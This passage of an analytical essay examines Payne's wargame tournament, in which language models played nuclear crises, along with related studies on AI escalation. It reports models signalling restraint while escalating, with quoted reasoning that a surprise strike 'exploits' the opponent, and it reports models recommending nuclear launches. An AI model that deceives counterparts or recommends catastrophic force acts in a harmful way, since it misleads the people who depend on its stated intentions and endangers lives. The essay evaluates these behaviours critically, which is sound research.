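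| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

An action counts as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200, but only 27% of the time between 200 and 500 and 40% above 500, where it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and breaking it when they are high.

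The measure exaggerates this pattern. In the conventional part of the ladder, an action can be five rungs away from the signal and still match. Above 200, nearly all neighbouring rungs are at least 75 points apart, so only the exact action counts as a match. Accidents may also widen the gap, since they happen only at nuclear levels and always escalate the action. But at least one of Claude's surprises was deliberate. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes the model's reasoning that the opponent probably expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

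The forecasts measure strategic reasoning more directly than wins do, because both sides move at once and have to anticipate each other. With $a_t$ as the opponent's actual action and $f_t$ as the forecast, the average error over $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|a_t-f_t|.$$

The signed forecast errors show whether each model overestimated or underestimated its opponents' aggression. On average, GPT-5.2's opponents acted 43 points more aggressively than it forecast, and Gemini's acted 55 points less aggressively. Claude's average signed error was close to zero.

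These forecasts are hard to judge because Payne doesn't compare them with a simple rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last action". That rule might do well against a player that makes the same move five turns in a row. The models also faced different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above 125, so large errors were unlikely.

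Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure includes every action from 450 upward, even the threats at 850 and 950. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike could be as low as 17 of 21. Some of those strikes may have been accidents. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice but had chosen a lower action both times. Only Gemini deliberately chose 1000, which it did once.

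No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this alarming, but the scoring may explain this, because a concession gains less territory than returning to the starting positions, whatever the opponent does. The models didn't see the scoring formula, but they did see how territory had changed after each turn.

### A reputation for bluffing

In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 played Gemini in a scenario where the loser's government would fall. GPT-5.2 had spent much of the game signalling more than it did. Its last three turns went like this:

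| Turn | Signal | Chosen action | Action after accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

Before turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had a record of not matching its actions to its statements, and forecast an all-out conventional attack, worth 100 points on the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, 625 points above the forecast. An accident then raised this by three rungs to an attack on cities, and Gemini lost.

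Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. The reputation certainly hurt Gemini, but GPT-5.2 may not have planned this, and Payne leaves open whether the effect was intentional. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was honest, and the reasoning Payne quotes is about being behind on territory and having to match an expected nuclear move, not about Gemini's disbelief.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had limits of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two groups:

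| Scenario | Turn limit | GPT-5.2's highest actions | Its wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising and declining powers | 40 | 175–450 | 0 of 3 |
| Test of an alliance | 40 | 125–250 | 0 of 1, plus a game against itself |
| Race for minerals | 15 | 450–725 | 2 of 2 |
| Military standoff | 12 | 850–950 | 2 of 2 |
| Regime survival | 20 | 725–1000 | 1 of 2 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 | 950–1000 | 1 of 2 |

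GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in games without deadlines to 200 in games with them, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines. Most of that drop came from its games against GPT-5.2, which lost to Claude three times without deadlines and beat it three times with them.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because these scenarios also describe more frightening situations. In the first-strike prompt, success requires "decisive nuclear action", and Gemini deliberately chose 1000 in that scenario. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The race for minerals is better evidence for the deadline's effect, since its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still used them. On the last turn of one such game, it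 reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". But it played only two games in that scenario. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

GPT-5.2 wasn't the only model to gamble at the last minute. In an open-ended game against it, Claude described its own position as catastrophic. On turn 40, the last possible turn, Claude signalled 175 but chose 850, and won. The Civilization VI model that levelled Toulouse was also trying to stop a rival from winning.

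### Reasoning, role-play or rules

Payne's games support the view that the models reason strategically to some extent. The models tracked their opponents' records, and GPT-5.2 changed its play when it could no longer wait. But the scoring also rewards a player who is about to lose for taking a nuclear gamble, so that move could result from bad incentives as well as from good reasoning.

The models may also be acting out the Cold War, since the two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that every model played both countries and the same briefings produced very different behaviour, so the history can't have dictated the outcome. This is a fair argument that the history wasn't the only cause, but each model could still be playing a familiar part in its own way.

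Some of the most striking quotations look like role-play. The briefing describes Beta's premier as someone whose unpredictability "keeps adversaries guessing". Before its first move in one game, Claude, playing Beta, wrote that its unpredictable reputation would "keep them guessing". Gemini's talk of "unpredictable bravado", which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", also echoes its briefing. GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy, so the briefing influenced some models more than others.

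*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to the models' training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn more about governments' threats than about their doubts.

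*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gives this idea some support by changing the language but not the incentives. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear power on a single final move against a country that couldn't retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To rule out a translation effect, Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

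Incentives also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which, when asked in English, launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when the sides were level or its own was ahead. GPT-5.2, which was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition, even when it was winning. Its restraint evidently depends on the set-up, perhaps because Payne's opponents could retaliate.

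### A wargame without assigned goals

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame of their own about two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson tried three versions:

- The players set their own aims. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
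- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the crisis turned nuclear.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives instead of the models' dispositions, but they stress that they ran each version too few times to tell whether this or the training-text explanation is right. Their first two versions differ from Payne's games by assigning no goals and allowing free-form moves, and they don't know which difference mattered.

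Together, the two studies narrow the possible explanations slightly. If the moves stayed free-form in the third version, as the description suggests, models don't need a menu of nuclear options to start a nuclear war. A menu and high stakes also aren't enough by themselves. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going above 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 under the same rules. So neither objectives nor a disposition shared by all language models can fully explain the escalation.

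A better test would run four versions of one crisis many times each, with and without an explicit objective and with and without a menu of options. Changing Payne's scoring so that an attacker lost territory for any nuclear strike would test the incentives directly. If a model still struck first, its choice would be much harder to attribute to the scoring.

### What such simulations are good for

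*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. The paper lists five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation-through-adjudication and failure of strategic imagination.

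The names suggest that people may pass off their own decision as the simulation's finding, or that a model may stop playing its assigned side or overlook options a person would think of. The two about adjudication concern games in which a language model also rules on what happens, so its wording can determine whether an attack succeeds. Payne's game avoids part of this problem by settling every turn with fixed, public code. But a fixed formula can also escalate a crisis, and Payne's gives a large reward to whoever uses nuclear weapons first.

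Matlin still thinks open-ended wargames are useful for stress-testing AI systems that might influence decisions. Panda and Reddie also accept that games between models reveal something about the models, but they consider it a "category error" to treat them as wargames, which exist to study human judgement. They would rather have models write scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely responses to human players, and analyse the notes afterwards.

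Payne is more optimistic, arguing that models could help researchers explore how crises unfold because they can play thousands of games, far more than people could. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will matter mainly by helping people think about escalation and bargaining, not by making launch decisions. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions.

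Payne adds that researchers would first need to calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. The tournament can't provide that calibration because it had no human players. Researchers could start by having people play under the same scoring and deadlines. If the human players also resorted to nuclear weapons on the last turn, the rules would probably explain much of what the models did.
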